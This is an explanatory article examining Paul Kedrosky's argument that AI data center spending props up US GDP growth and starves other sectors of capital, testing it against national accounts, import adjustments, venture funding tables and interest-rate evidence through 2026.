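# Paul Kedrosky on AI investment, hidden economic weakness and the crowding out of other sectors

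## What Kedrosky argues and how he measures AI spending

Paul Kedrosky, an investor and writer, has argued since July 2025 that spending on artificial intelligence has become large enough to distort the picture of the whole US economy. He focuses on AI capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and the chips, servers, networking and power equipment inside them. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. Kedrosky argues that this spending lifts the growth figures while much of the economy stagnates, and that it draws capital away from manufacturers and from young companies outside AI.

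Kedrosky is a partner at SK Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in early-stage companies, and a research fellow at MIT. He also writes a newsletter for hedge funds, a habit left over from working at a brokerage firm, as he told the journalist Derek Thompson (Thompson, in *This Is How the AI Bubble Could Burst*). The argument began with a post of July 2025, "Honey, AI Capex is Eating the Economy", and a follow-up came in August, *Honey, AI Capex Keeps Eating… Everything*. In the September interview with Thompson, Kedrosky said that data center spending had probably supplied about half of US growth in the first half of 2025. By the time of a second interview, Thompson (2026), in *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, the range had become 50 to 80%, "depending on the quarter and whose numbers you use". The fullest statement of the case lies between the two, in a conversation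 with the economist Paul Krugman recorded on December 3, 2025 (Krugman, in *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*). It contains three claims:

1. Masking. AI capex keeps total growth looking healthy while other sectors are weak. Kedrosky called it "a giant private sector stimulus program" and, citing an OECD report, said that without it the US was arguably in recession in the first half of 2025.
2. Crowding out. Money that flows to one sector does not flow to others. Kedrosky described the market for risk capital, meaning money for uncertain ventures, as one of the narrowest in 30 years. A growing company with no AI component is "out of luck", and a manufacturer outside semiconductors that needs a lot of capital finds it "virtually impossible" to raise. Krugman likened this to Dutch disease, the decline of a country's other industries when one booming sector raises their costs, and Kedrosky agreed.
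3. Misread causes. Anyone who overlooks AI capex will credit growth to something else, such as tariffs, much as Kedrosky's dog believes that barking makes the mailman leave. The same person may see manufacturers struggling to raise money and conclude that tariffs ought to be higher.

One of these claims can be false while another is true. AI capex could mask weakness elsewhere without taking capital from other firms, or it could deprive other firms of capital in an economy that was otherwise doing well. The third claim is true only if at least one of the others is. All three require AI capex to be large, so they depend heavily on the estimate of its size.

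### How GDP counts the spending

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces in a given period. Statisticians add up consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtract imports because the other items include foreign goods. AI capex counts as nonresidential fixed investment, the part of investment that covers all business spending on structures, equipment and intellectual property such as software. A $1 million server imported from Taiwan raises investment by $1 million and lowers net exports by the same amount.

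A category's contribution to growth is the number of percentage points it adds to GDP growth, which is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. A category that makes up 4% of GDP and grows by 25% in a year contributes one percentage point. If the other 96% of the economy grows by 1%, it contributes 0.96 points, and the small category accounts for slightly more than half of total growth. If the other 96% grows by only 0.1%, the small category still contributes one point, but its share of total growth rises to 91%.

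The second case is close to what happened in early 2025. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software, about 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of the year, according to Fortune's *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (2025). That percentage depends as much on how weak the rest of the economy is as on how big the boom is.

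Spending in a boom also has to keep rising to keep contributing to GDP growth. If spending in the 4% category had stayed the same the following year, its contribution would have been zero. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok (2026), therefore looks at the change in each boom's share of GDP. By his figures, data center capex rises from 0.6% of GDP in 2023 to a forecast 3.1% in 2027, an increase of 2.5 percentage points. Telecom's share rose by 0.4 points in the late 1990s, and housing's by 2.2 points between the mid-1990s and 2005.

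### The 2025 estimate, step by step

The national accounts have no line for AI. Krugman complained to Kedrosky that the usual substitute, information equipment plus software, includes technology unrelated to AI and leaves out data center buildings. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), describes a similar problem with company accounts, which is that hyperscalers' reported capex includes non-AI projects and misses the growing amount of capacity they lease. Kedrosky still preferred to build his estimate from company figures. He thought firms were eager to publicize their spending, partly to scare off competitors, which is a reason to trust announced plans less than money already spent.

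The July 2025 post gave a figure of about 2% of GDP for 2025. In the passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced (Willison (2025)), Kedrosky credited it to "one analyst", whose work he had found via Ed Conard, and who had started from Nvidia's data center sales and applied "a standard multiplier". Nvidia is the main supplier of AI chips. The technology site Wccftech spelled out the arithmetic, treating it as Kedrosky's own, in *AI CapEx Might Equal ~2 Percent Of US GDP In 2025* (2025):

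1. Nvidia's data center revenue was running at $156 billion a year.
2. If Nvidia receives half of all AI capex, the total is $312 billion.
3. A multiplier of 2 turns that into $624 billion.
4. Against a GDP of $30 trillion, $624 billion is 2.08%.

The starting point, multiplier and result all match the post's wording, so the reconstruction is probably right, even if someone else first did the calculation.

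Kedrosky's estimate counts Nvidia's worldwide sales but divides by US GDP. When the research group Epoch AI estimates spending on data center networking, it assumes a US share of about 70%, in line with where hyperscalers spend. Applying that share here would cut $312 billion to about $218 billion, or 0.7% of GDP. The 50% share for Nvidia is a round-number guess. Kedrosky told Thompson that chips make up 50 to 60% of the cost of a data center, and at 60% the worldwide total falls to $260 billion.

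The multiplier is the most serious of the three. A multiplier is the total change in GDP per dollar of initial spending, including later spending by the people who receive that money. A multiplier of 2 assumes that recipients spend half of each dollar on domestic goods, so the first dollar leads to another 50 cents of spending, then 25 cents, and so on, for a total approaching two dollars. That is generous for data centers, because much of the money immediately goes abroad to pay for imported hardware. Even with a well-chosen multiplier, the extra $312 billion would be workers' spending on things like groceries and rent, which may result from AI capex but isn't part of it.

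This explains why a lower figure, 1.2% of GDP, is also attributed to Kedrosky. The Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox, in an article on Advisor Perspectives (2025), reported that Kedrosky had compared his estimate of 1.2% with 1% for telecom and 6% for railroads. The asset manager Robeco, in *Intelligent infrastructure*, credits all three numbers to Exante Data, the research firm of Jens Nordvig. Nordvig extrapolated from Nvidia's revenue to estimate $387 billion of spending on AI data centers in 2025, which Fox puts at 1.3% of GDP, up from 0.3% in 2023. The 1.2% and 2% figures therefore cover much the same spending, before and after a multiplier.

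In the July post, Kedrosky also put AI capex at around 20% of the railroad peak. He made this comparison correctly, dividing 1.2% of GDP by 6% with no multiplier on either side. Fortune (2025) reported his estimate as nearing 2% of GDP and followed it directly with his line about approaching the railroad boom. Comparing 2.08% with 6% would put AI at 35% of the railroad peak, but only the AI figure includes a multiplier; the railroad figure leaves out the effects on the railroads' own workers and suppliers. Wccftech wrongly wrote that railroad spending had peaked at about 20% of GDP.

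### Railroads, telecom and two figures from December

The economics blogger Smith (2025), in *Will data centers crash the economy?*, noticed that Kedrosky's chart compared AI spending with telecom spending in 2020, when companies were building 5G and fiber networks, rather than in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom. US telecom capex reached $120 billion in 2000, or about 1.2% of GDP, and Slok gives the same peak. In mid-2025, then, AI spending had matched the telecom boom but not yet exceeded it. Smith thought Kedrosky's point still held because AI spending was still rising, and events have since confirmed this.

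Fox added that telecom was only part of the 1990s boom, because other businesses were also spending heavily on computers and software. Spending on all information processing equipment and software was 4.6% of GDP at the end of 2000 and 4.4% in the second quarter of 2025.

The 6% figure for railroads is an extreme. Fox's historical series approaches that level near the start of the 1870s, averages 2.4% over the 1870s and 1880s, and drops to 0.3% in the depression after 1893. AI capex in 2025 was about half the 2.4% average, compared with the one-fifth Kedrosky gave when he measured it against the railroad boom. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), a finance professor at Columbia, also puts railroads at 2.4% for 1865 to 1890 in *Financing the AI Buildout*, with 1.1% for electrification, 1.6% for the interstate highways and 0.8% for telecom between 1996 and 2003. He projected an average of 2.8% for AI between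 2025 and 2032. A later version for Brookings raised that to 3.63%, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). These projections compare planned AI spending with what earlier builders actually spent, and Krugman (2026), in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, predicts that a shortage of finance and public hostility will postpone or cancel many of the projects.

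Kedrosky was less precise with numbers in the December conversation. When Krugman asked how large AI capex had become as a share of GDP, he answered, "nonresidential fixed investment, probably around 14% now". Spending by all American businesses on all fixed assets is roughly 14% of GDP, and it was close to that well before the AI boom. AI alone cannot have reached 14%, because all information equipment and software came to 4.4% of GDP. Kedrosky may have meant that AI made up 14% of nonresidential fixed investment, which would be about 2% of GDP. That is high for late 2025 but the right order of magnitude.

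He also said that AI capex in the first half of 2025 was "probably" running at over $1 trillion a year. Nordvig's estimate for the whole of 2025 was $387 billion. By Fox's count, the five biggest corporate spenders were investing at an annual pace of $313 billion in the second quarter, some of it abroad. Even in the third quarter of 2026, four hyperscalers spent a record $210 billion, equivalent to $840 billion a year, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. Kedrosky's figure is consistent with 4.4% of a $30 trillion GDP, which is $1.3 trillion. If he derived it that way, he was using the broad category of equipment plus software that Krugman objected to moments later.

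### AI capex in late 2026

The most recent national accounts figure comes from the economics writer Matthew Klein. In the third quarter of 2026, business spending on computers, telecom equipment and data center shells equaled 2.5% of GDP, up from a stable average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024 (Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*). AI spending is less than the full 2.5%, since offices still buy ordinary computers, but probably more than the 1.2-point rise, because some firms may have cut other technology purchases to pay for AI.

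In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Epoch AI also measures spending above an earlier trend. It estimates this spending at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, out of 1.5% for all computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's definition is narrower than Klein's, and its figure is two quarters older.

As a cross-check, company accounts show that the four hyperscalers spent $210 billion in the third quarter, about 2.6% of US GDP. If 70% of that stayed in the country, the domestic part was about 1.8%. This leaves out smaller builders and leased capacity, and includes some spending unrelated to AI. A reasonable central estimate for late 2026 is a little under 2% of GDP, within a range of 1.2% to 2.5%. The 2% estimate from July 2025 relied on a multiplier, but about fifteen months later it was roughly true without one. It still measures what companies buy,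 much of which is produced in other countries.

### How long the assets last

Kedrosky has argued since the first post that AI data centers are less durable than railroads. He told Krugman that a data center full of chips is like "a warehouse full of bananas". He blames physical wear rather than obsolescence, the more common explanation, because training a model runs the chips at full capacity around the clock and the heat damages them. He put the mean time between failures at about two and a half years, and said that a data center with 10,000 or 20,000 chips should expect to lose one every three or four hours. These figures do not quite agree, since at that mean 10,000 chips would lose one about every two hours, while one every three or four hours implies an average life nearer four years. On either figure the chips would fail long before a railroad needed replacing, although Kedrosky told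 Thompson in 2026 that about half of the track built at the peak was eventually abandoned.

Developers reply that the building, with its power supply and cooling, will outlast many generations of chips. Kedrosky answers that most of the money goes into the chips, and Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimates support him. A 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. If that equipment lasts five years, the owner must spend more than $1.1 billion a year to maintain the same capacity. GDP does not subtract depreciation, so replacement equipment counts in full as investment, as new capacity would.

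## Does AI spending hide a weak economy?

AI capital spending hides a weak economy only if it supplies a large part of measured growth while the rest of the economy is weak. The usual test is growth without AI, which is GDP growth minus the contribution of AI-related categories, with everything else held fixed. This accounting figure does not show how fast the economy would have grown if nobody had built the data centers.

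In a July 2025 post, Kedrosky compared AI spending to a private stimulus program, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported. He also estimated there that without AI spending, GDP would have shrunk at an annual rate of about 2.1% in the first quarter of 2025. Official figures at the time showed a fall of 0.5%, so he was crediting AI spending with about 1.6 percentage points. He later gave AI's contribution as a share of total growth, first as more than half and then as 50 to 80%.

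These claims are all about contributions to growth, which are easy to confuse with levels of spending. According to Fortune, Renaissance Macro Research had estimated that the AI buildout added more dollars to GDP growth in 2025 than consumer spending did. Axios confused the two when it wrote that a few companies were spending more than 340 million American consumers. Consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, and AI capex was then 2% at most.

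### The first half of 2025

Kedrosky's remark about recession is based on the December 2025 Economic Outlook from the OECD (2025), an organization of mostly rich countries. The report puts US growth in the first half of 2025 at an annual rate of 1.1%, or −0.1% without AI-related investment, which it defines as information processing equipment and software. The OECD did not call this a recession, and a decline of 0.1% is closer to a standstill. It also described growth over the following months as more robust and "less reliant on AI investment", which Kedrosky left out.

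Furman's figure of 92% comes from the same two categories and implies almost the same result, growth of 0.1% without them. But he thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other sectors would have grown faster. Very roughly, that might have replaced half of what AI contributed. On his numbers, growth would then have been a little over half of what it was.

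*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives revised growth figures of 0.1% for the first quarter of 2025 and 4% for the second, an average of about 2% instead of the OECD's 1.1%. If AI still contributed the 1.2 points implied by the OECD's figures, the rest of the economy added about 0.8 points. This is a rough estimate because the revisions may also have raised AI investment, but the near-zero estimates from late 2025 are out of date.

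### Deducting imports

A larger problem is that both calculations subtract investment in AI hardware but leave in the imports of that hardware, which count as a negative. This makes the rest of the economy look weaker than it was. The OECD acknowledged elsewhere in its report that rapid growth in equipment imports implied "a more modest net impact on domestic output growth".

Soto and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists, show how to make the import adjustment. They combine software, data centers, power facilities, and computers and peripherals, then include net exports of computers, peripherals and parts. The calculation has three steps:

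1. Multiply each category's share of GDP in the previous quarter by its real growth during the quarter, then multiply by four to get an annual rate. A category that makes up 1% of GDP and grows by 5% in a quarter contributes 0.2 points.
2. Add a small correction for compounding. If GDP grows by 1% in a quarter, the annual rate is 4.06%, and each category receives part of the extra 0.06 according to its share of GDP.
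3. Scale down the trade figures, because households buy some of the imported computers. The weight for imports is capital goods divided by capital goods plus consumer goods, excluding cars and food. If a country imported $60 billion of capital goods and $40 billion of consumer goods, the weight would be 0.6.

The economists publish their quarterly results in a chart and a data file, and Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reported two of them. In the fourth quarter of 2025, AI-related investment added 0.75 percentage points to growth and net imports took away 0.61, for a net contribution of 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, the investment added 0.73 points and imports took away 0.45.

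It is unclear whether the 0.73 points are counted before or after subtracting the drag from imports. Axios added that the contribution would have been larger without imports, which implies that the drag has already been subtracted and that the investment itself added about 1.18 points. If the drag has not been subtracted, only 0.28 points would remain. That fits poorly with an estimate by Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm. In a remark reproduced by the newsletter Platypus Economics, he attributed about half of that quarter's 2.1% growth, or about one point, to AI even after allowing for imports.

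Even the adjusted figures may be a little high. Step 3 uses the mix of all imported goods, but businesses probably buy a larger share of imported computers than of imports in general. The adjustment also covers only computers and their parts. According to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, cited by Axios, computer hardware is only about half of AI-related imports, and the rest includes electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems.

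One quarter's net contribution is also less reliable than a full year's, because an imported server that arrives in December and goes into a data center in January can lower net exports in one quarter and raise investment in the next. Changes in inventories make up the difference.

### Why the estimates differ

In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026), James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, compares several ways to estimate AI's share of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. His broadest measure counts software, data centers and all information processing equipment, and accounts for 50% of growth. That equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Counting only computers and peripherals as equipment lowers the share to 44%, and also deducting net imports of computers and chips lowers it to 36%. Knightley considers the last figure the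 fairest, but rounds it down to about a third because some of the spending has nothing to do with AI.

Using similar data, the economics blog Econbrowser found a smaller contribution to GDP. In its *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), investment in information equipment and software is roughly offset by imports of computers and semiconductors, except in the second quarter of 2026. Soto and colleagues subtract less for imports because they leave out semiconductors and scale down the rest.

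Other estimates add research and development. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, from the St. Louis Fed (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), includes it alongside hardware, software and data centers when comparing the boom with the dot-com era. Fortune (2026) calculated that equipment, software and research supplied 1.52 percentage points of the 2% growth in the first quarter of 2026. That figure includes drug companies' laboratories and does not subtract imports.

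*An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, by Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, measures AI's contribution to growth against normal investment, because companies bought computers and software before the AI boom. Categories that AI might plausibly affect added 0.4 percentage points to growth in an average year from 2007 to 2019, and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025. The excess is about 0.35 points, before deducting imports, which Bivens thinks could easily be a third or more of the equipment.

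Bivens's argument for a baseline is sound, but his figure of 0.76 looks low. The OECD's estimate for the same six months is 1.2 points, even though it covers fewer categories. Bivens may have averaged over a longer period or not converted the half-year figure to an annual rate. With the OECD's figure, the excess over the baseline would be about 0.8 points.

Allen's estimate for 2025 is also low. He told Fortune that AI-related sectors supplied 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% average growth in the first three quarters (Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*).

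| Estimate | Period | Imports deducted? | Points of GDP growth | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Fortune | First half of 2025 | No | | 92% |
| OECD | First half of 2025 | No | 1.2 of 1.1 | Over 100% |
| Allen, in Edwards | First three quarters of 2025 | Not stated | 0.3 of 2.5 | 12% |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Yes | 0.14 of 0.2 | 70% |
| Fortune | First quarter of 2026 | No | 1.52 of 2.0 | 76% |
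| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 0.73 of 2.1 | 35% |
| Knightley, broad measure | Year to second quarter of 2026 | No | | 50% |
| Knightley, less imports | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Yes | | 36% |

AI's share of growth can be misleading. In the fourth quarter of 2025, AI's contribution was the smallest in the table, yet it made up 70% of growth because revisions have since cut total growth to 0.2%. The headline figure was itself weak, partly because of a long government shutdown, so AI spending didn't mask any weakness that quarter.

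Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, noted from company accounts that the five biggest cloud companies increased their quarterly capital spending from under $80 billion to about $150 billion in the year to the first quarter of 2026. That increase appears to account for about one percentage point of the 6% rise in nominal GDP. Klein warned that it was far from clear how much of this spending, if any, contributed to growth, although he thought official figures might also omit some activity.

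### How weak is the rest of the economy?

Kedrosky thought AI was masking flat consumption, weak job growth and declining housebuilding, according to the blog post *26 August 2025* (2025). Housing investment was still falling in the third quarter of 2026, at a 3.3% annual rate. It was the sixth fall in seven quarters, according to the Associated Press (Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

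Job growth slowed sharply in 2025, and the OECD reported that rates of hiring and quitting were the lowest in more than a decade. But unemployment hardly rose, because immigration had fallen and the labor force was growing more slowly. The slowdown in hiring therefore makes the drop in demand look larger than it was.

"Flat" no longer describes consumption well. Consumer spending grew at a 2.4% rate in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 3.8% in the third quarter of 2026. But Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market* that real consumer spending stalled in September, and Brown reported that it stalled again in October.

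The best evidence of weakness is the fall in business investment outside AI. Allen found that in the fourth quarter of 2025, investment in computers and communications equipment rose by 61% while investment in other equipment fell by 17%, a decline he called "worryingly broad-based". Knightley's figures show that business investment outside technology fell year on year for six quarters in a row, up to the first quarter of 2026.

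Fortune's numbers for that quarter support the same conclusion. Total business investment added 1.48 points to growth, but equipment, software and research added 1.52, so the rest subtracted slightly. The economist Dean Baker adds in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that spending on structures other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025, and real spending on other equipment has barely risen in two years.

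Final sales to private domestic purchasers, a popular measure of underlying strength sometimes called core GDP, makes this weakness harder to see. It adds consumption to private fixed investment and leaves out trade, inventories and government. Because it doesn't subtract imports, it counts the full value of an imported server. The BEA (2026), which compiles the accounts, put core growth at 4.2% and GDP growth at 1.5% in its second estimate for the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter the figures were 5.8% and 4.3%. Analysts use the core measure to filter out noise, but during a boom in imported hardware it overstates how much American producers are benefiting.

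### The stock market's contribution

AI also supports spending through share prices. Households tend to spend a little more when their shares rise in value, which economists call the wealth effect. The national accounts record this spending as consumption, so figures for growth without AI include it as part of the rest of the economy.

Bivens thinks stock-market wealth has supported spending more than capex has. In his example, share prices fall from 40 times earnings to 30, which cuts households' $40 trillion in stocks by $10 trillion. If people spend two cents less for each dollar lost, consumption falls by $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP, nearly twice his 0.35-point estimate for excess capex.

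Knightley assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each dollar of added wealth, because most of the gains have gone to rich households, who spend less of them. Household financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which at that rate means about $500 billion of extra spending. He spreads this over the whole period and gets $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. Economists more often apply such a rate to every year that the wealth lasts. In that case, annual spending is now $500 billion higher after rising by about $140 billion each year, so the effect on annual growth is still roughly 0.4 percentage points. Knightley credits AI with the entire increase in wealth, so this is an upper estimate for his chosen spending rate.

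Econbrowser cites a larger estimate by Bigot and Espic, who attribute about half of 2025's 2% consumption growth to rising wealth. Econbrowser estimates that without that one percentage point, GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a point lower.

These estimates are similar to or larger than the import-adjusted contribution of capex in the two quarters that Axios reported. They also weaken the case that strong consumption is independent of AI. Baker calculates that total real wages rose 0.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, too little to support the growth in consumer spending. He thinks households are partly drawing on savings and that richer ones are spending their stock gains.

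Bivens calculates that the wealth effect and excess capex together, rounded up aggressively, account for close to one percentage point of growth over a year. Losing all of that growth quickly could bring the economy near a recession, and he considers both sources fragile. He does not conclude, however, that AI is the only thing preventing a US recession.

### Investment growth or GDP growth?

Kedrosky's claim holds up well for business investment. AI-related categories have supplied nearly all of its growth since early 2025, and the total hides a long decline in other kinds of investment. Deducting imports does not change this, because a company that buys an imported server is still investing. It only lowers the estimate of how much that investment adds to American output.

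Kedrosky's range of 50 to 80% of GDP growth roughly matches the 2026 estimates that ignore imports, which run from Knightley's 50% to Fortune's 76%. With imports deducted, the best estimate for the year to mid-2026 is about a third. That is a large share for spending equal to around 2% of GDP, but most of the growth came from other sources.

The third quarter of 2026 is the hardest to fit to Kedrosky's account. The first official estimate put growth at 3.4%. Consumer spending, which is two-thirds of GDP, grew at a 3.8% rate and contributed about 2.5 points. Business investment, which is about 14% of GDP, grew at a 12.7% rate and contributed about 1.8 points. Even if AI had accounted for all of that investment growth and every server had been made in America, it would have supplied only about half of total growth. But Baker reports that real imports rose at a 19.7% rate, led by chips and related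 products. James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), attributed most of the improvement over the previous quarter to inventories. The later revision to 4.3% reflected stronger consumer spending as well as more AI investment.

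## Does AI investment take capital from other sectors?

Kedrosky links weak investment in other sectors to AI, though the weakness could have other causes. In his August 2025 post, he wrote that capital was moving into AI "at the expense of other sectors" and that entire categories were going without. In December, he told Krugman that risk capital was about the narrowest it had been in 30 years. Venture money, growth capital and secondary credit were all going to AI, he said, leaving companies without an AI component "out of luck". He compared the US to Taiwan, where he said chipmakers have abundant capital but a manufacturer of anything else "cannot get a loan".

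The claim that AI investment takes capital from other sectors could mean that their share of funding has fallen, that the amount they raise has fallen, or that AI has caused that amount to fall. If AI companies raise more and other sectors raise the same amount, the other sectors' share still falls. If the amount they raise does fall, the cause may be something else, such as the end of a period of very low interest rates. Only a reduction caused by AI is crowding out, and it has to be measured against what other sectors would have raised without AI. Companies in those sectors could therefore be crowded out even if they raise more than they did last year.

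AI could take resources from other sectors through three channels:

1. Interest rates. AI companies borrow heavily, or spend cash they would otherwise have saved. Lenders can then charge everyone more, and a project that was worth building at 5% is no longer worth building at 6%.
2. Reallocation by investors. A venture fund has a limited pot of money and expects AI to earn the most, so it puts more of the pot there. Other companies have to accept worse terms or go without, even if interest rates have not moved.
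3. Physical inputs. Data centers buy memory chips, electricity and electricians' time faster than supply can grow. A carmaker or homebuilder then pays more or waits, whether or not it needs a loan.

### Full employment and long-lived assets

The interest rate channel depends on how close the economy is to full employment. Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, explains this with the textbook case of a government deficit. When many workers and factories are idle, extra spending puts them to work and raises incomes. People save part of the new income, which helps finance the borrowing, and businesses with more customers may also invest more (economists call this crowding in). Near full employment, there is little idle capacity, so the extra spending has to draw workers and materials away from other uses. This happens through higher interest rates, which reduce spending elsewhere. Krugman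 thinks the US is now near full employment, with fairly low unemployment and high inflation, and that a private spending boom works in the same way as a deficit.

Higher interest rates raise the yearly cost of long-lived assets proportionally more than that of short-lived ones. Suppose a chip lasts five years and a house lasts fifty, and the buyers of both borrow at 5%. In the first year, the chip costs its owner 25% of its price (20% in depreciation and 5% in interest), and the house costs 7% (2% plus 5%). If the interest rate rises to 6%, the yearly cost of the chip goes up by 4% and that of the house by about 14%. Because chips are short-lived and AI companies expect very high returns, these companies may be the last to cut back as their borrowing pushes rates up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their borrowing as "almost yield-agnostic", according to Ma (2026), in *Wall Street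 used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*.

### Venture funding

Kedrosky's description is easiest to check against venture capital data. The figures below are for the US, in billions of dollars. Those up to mid-2026 come from *Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026), a report by the data company PitchBook and the venture capital industry's trade association. The nine-month total comes from *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). The non-AI column is the total minus AI, calculated before rounding.

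| Period | Total | AI | Non-AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 156 | 38 | 118 | 25% |
| 2021 | 359 | 121 | 237 | 34% |
| 2022 | 237 | 84 | 153 | 36% |
| 2023 | 166 | 71 | 96 | 42% |
| 2024 | 215 | 116 | 99 | 54% |
| 2025 | 319 | 209 | 110 | 65% |
| First half of 2026 | 413 | 356 | 57 | 86% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 516 | 427 | 89 | 83% |

The non-AI share of funding has collapsed, but the amount has risen every year since 2023 and would reach about $119 billion in 2026 at the pace of the first nine months. Non-AI funding fell sharply between 2021 and 2023, but AI funding was falling too, so AI cannot have taken that money. Stanford and colleagues describe 2021 as a year when low interest rates and abundant cash lifted the whole market.

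Small deals show the same pattern. Rounds under $100 million fell from 43.8% of all venture dollars in 2024 to 12.5% in the first half of 2026. But they still raised $51 billion in those six months, a slightly faster pace than the roughly $94 billion they raised in all of 2024. NVCA (2026), the trade association's yearbook, describes 2025 as two markets added together, with the non-AI market resembling "a normal, healthy venture year".

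It also attributes the AI boom largely to corporations and sovereign wealth funds. It estimates that about 30% of AI venture capital involves hyperscalers funding AI labs, with the money circulating between them. Much of that money would probably not have gone to medical device startups otherwise.

Kedrosky's point about how hard it is to raise money has better support. According to PitchBook, about 12% of the AI companies that first raised venture capital in 2025 have already raised a second round, compared with 7% of non-AI companies. In rounds at Series D or later, the median AI company was valued at $4.25 billion before the new money and the median non-AI company at $644 million. J.P. Morgan writes in the same report that cash remains "highly selective" for startups without a strong AI story. After inflation, the $110 billion in non-AI funding in 2025 was roughly a quarter below the 2019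 level.

Some of this is instead because few startups have been going public or finding buyers, so the pension funds and endowments that back venture funds have had little money returned to reinvest. NVCA reports that venture firms raised $67 billion in 2025, the least in nine years, and that only 101 first-time funds finished raising money, compared with 457 in 2021. However, very young companies are doing better than Kedrosky suggests. More than 10,000 are on course to raise a first round in 2026, which would be a record.

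The AI label is also broad. In its list of leading startups, PitchBook tags the payments company Stripe and the prediction market Polymarket as AI, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the apparent shift toward AI may therefore reflect a change in how companies describe themselves. That would fit Kedrosky's remark about needing an AI component, but it would also mean that plenty of money labeled AI still goes to payments and other ordinary software businesses.

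### Interest rates

For most of the period Kedrosky was describing, the big AI companies borrowed little. According to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, they paid for nearly all their investment out of earnings until late 2025, when capex overtook operating cash flow and they raised more than $100 billion in new debt. Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research had argued in August 2025 that AI spending was crowding out other sectors indirectly, by lifting share prices, which loosened financial conditions and gave the Federal Reserve a reason to keep rates high (Ma (2025), in *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect*).

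Borrowing has since become very large. In *Fuel for Expansion*, an analysis for TD Bank, Bushmeneva (2026) counts more than $250 billion of AI-related bonds in the first half of 2026. She says this is 20% of corporate issuance, but her total of roughly $2 trillion would make it closer to 12.5%.

Long-term interest rates have also risen. In August the Treasury sold 30-year bonds at 5.216%, the highest rate since 2001, according to a Bloomberg report in Debt Serious' *Weekly Debt Capital Markets Digest*. In October Krugman called the AI boom the main cause of soaring long-term rates, and cited New York Times reporting that higher rates were hurting the rest of the economy without slowing AI. A Reuters columnist thought AI capital spending was perhaps influencing bonds more than the oil shock from the Iran war.

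Credit markets, however, look healthy. Bushmeneva finds that bank lending to businesses was up 10% from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026, banks were easing their terms, and bond spreads were narrow. A spread is the interest a company pays above the rate on Treasury bonds, and for companies with good credit ratings it was about one percentage point. Global Finance's *AI* likewise takes narrow spreads as a sign that AI has done little harm to other borrowers so far.

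But crowding out may not show up in spreads. A company pays the Treasury rate plus the spread, so if AI borrowing raises the Treasury rate, every company pays more while spreads stay the same. The market strategist Ed Yardeni thinks this has happened. Ma reports his argument that eager investors have moved money out of Treasuries and into AI bonds, and that the government has had to offer higher yields to find buyers.

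The economist Hanno Lustig instead attributes the same narrow spreads to investors coming to see federal debt as riskier, according to Conversable Economist (2026). As evidence, he cites companies such as Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson, which by the fall of 2025 could borrow long-term more cheaply than the government. The big wave of AI debt was only just beginning then, so the timing supports his explanation for at least part of the change. The federal deficit is also heading for $2 trillion this fiscal year, several times the AI bond issuance that Bushmeneva counted in six months, and inflation has risen with oil prices.

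PIMCO, a large bond investor, adds that long-term yields have tended to fall around major AI news, including new model releases since 2023. This is evidence against the idea that AI raises rates by leading investors to expect faster growth. It is weaker evidence about whether AI companies' borrowing raises rates, because investors learn little from a model release about how many bonds Meta will sell next year.

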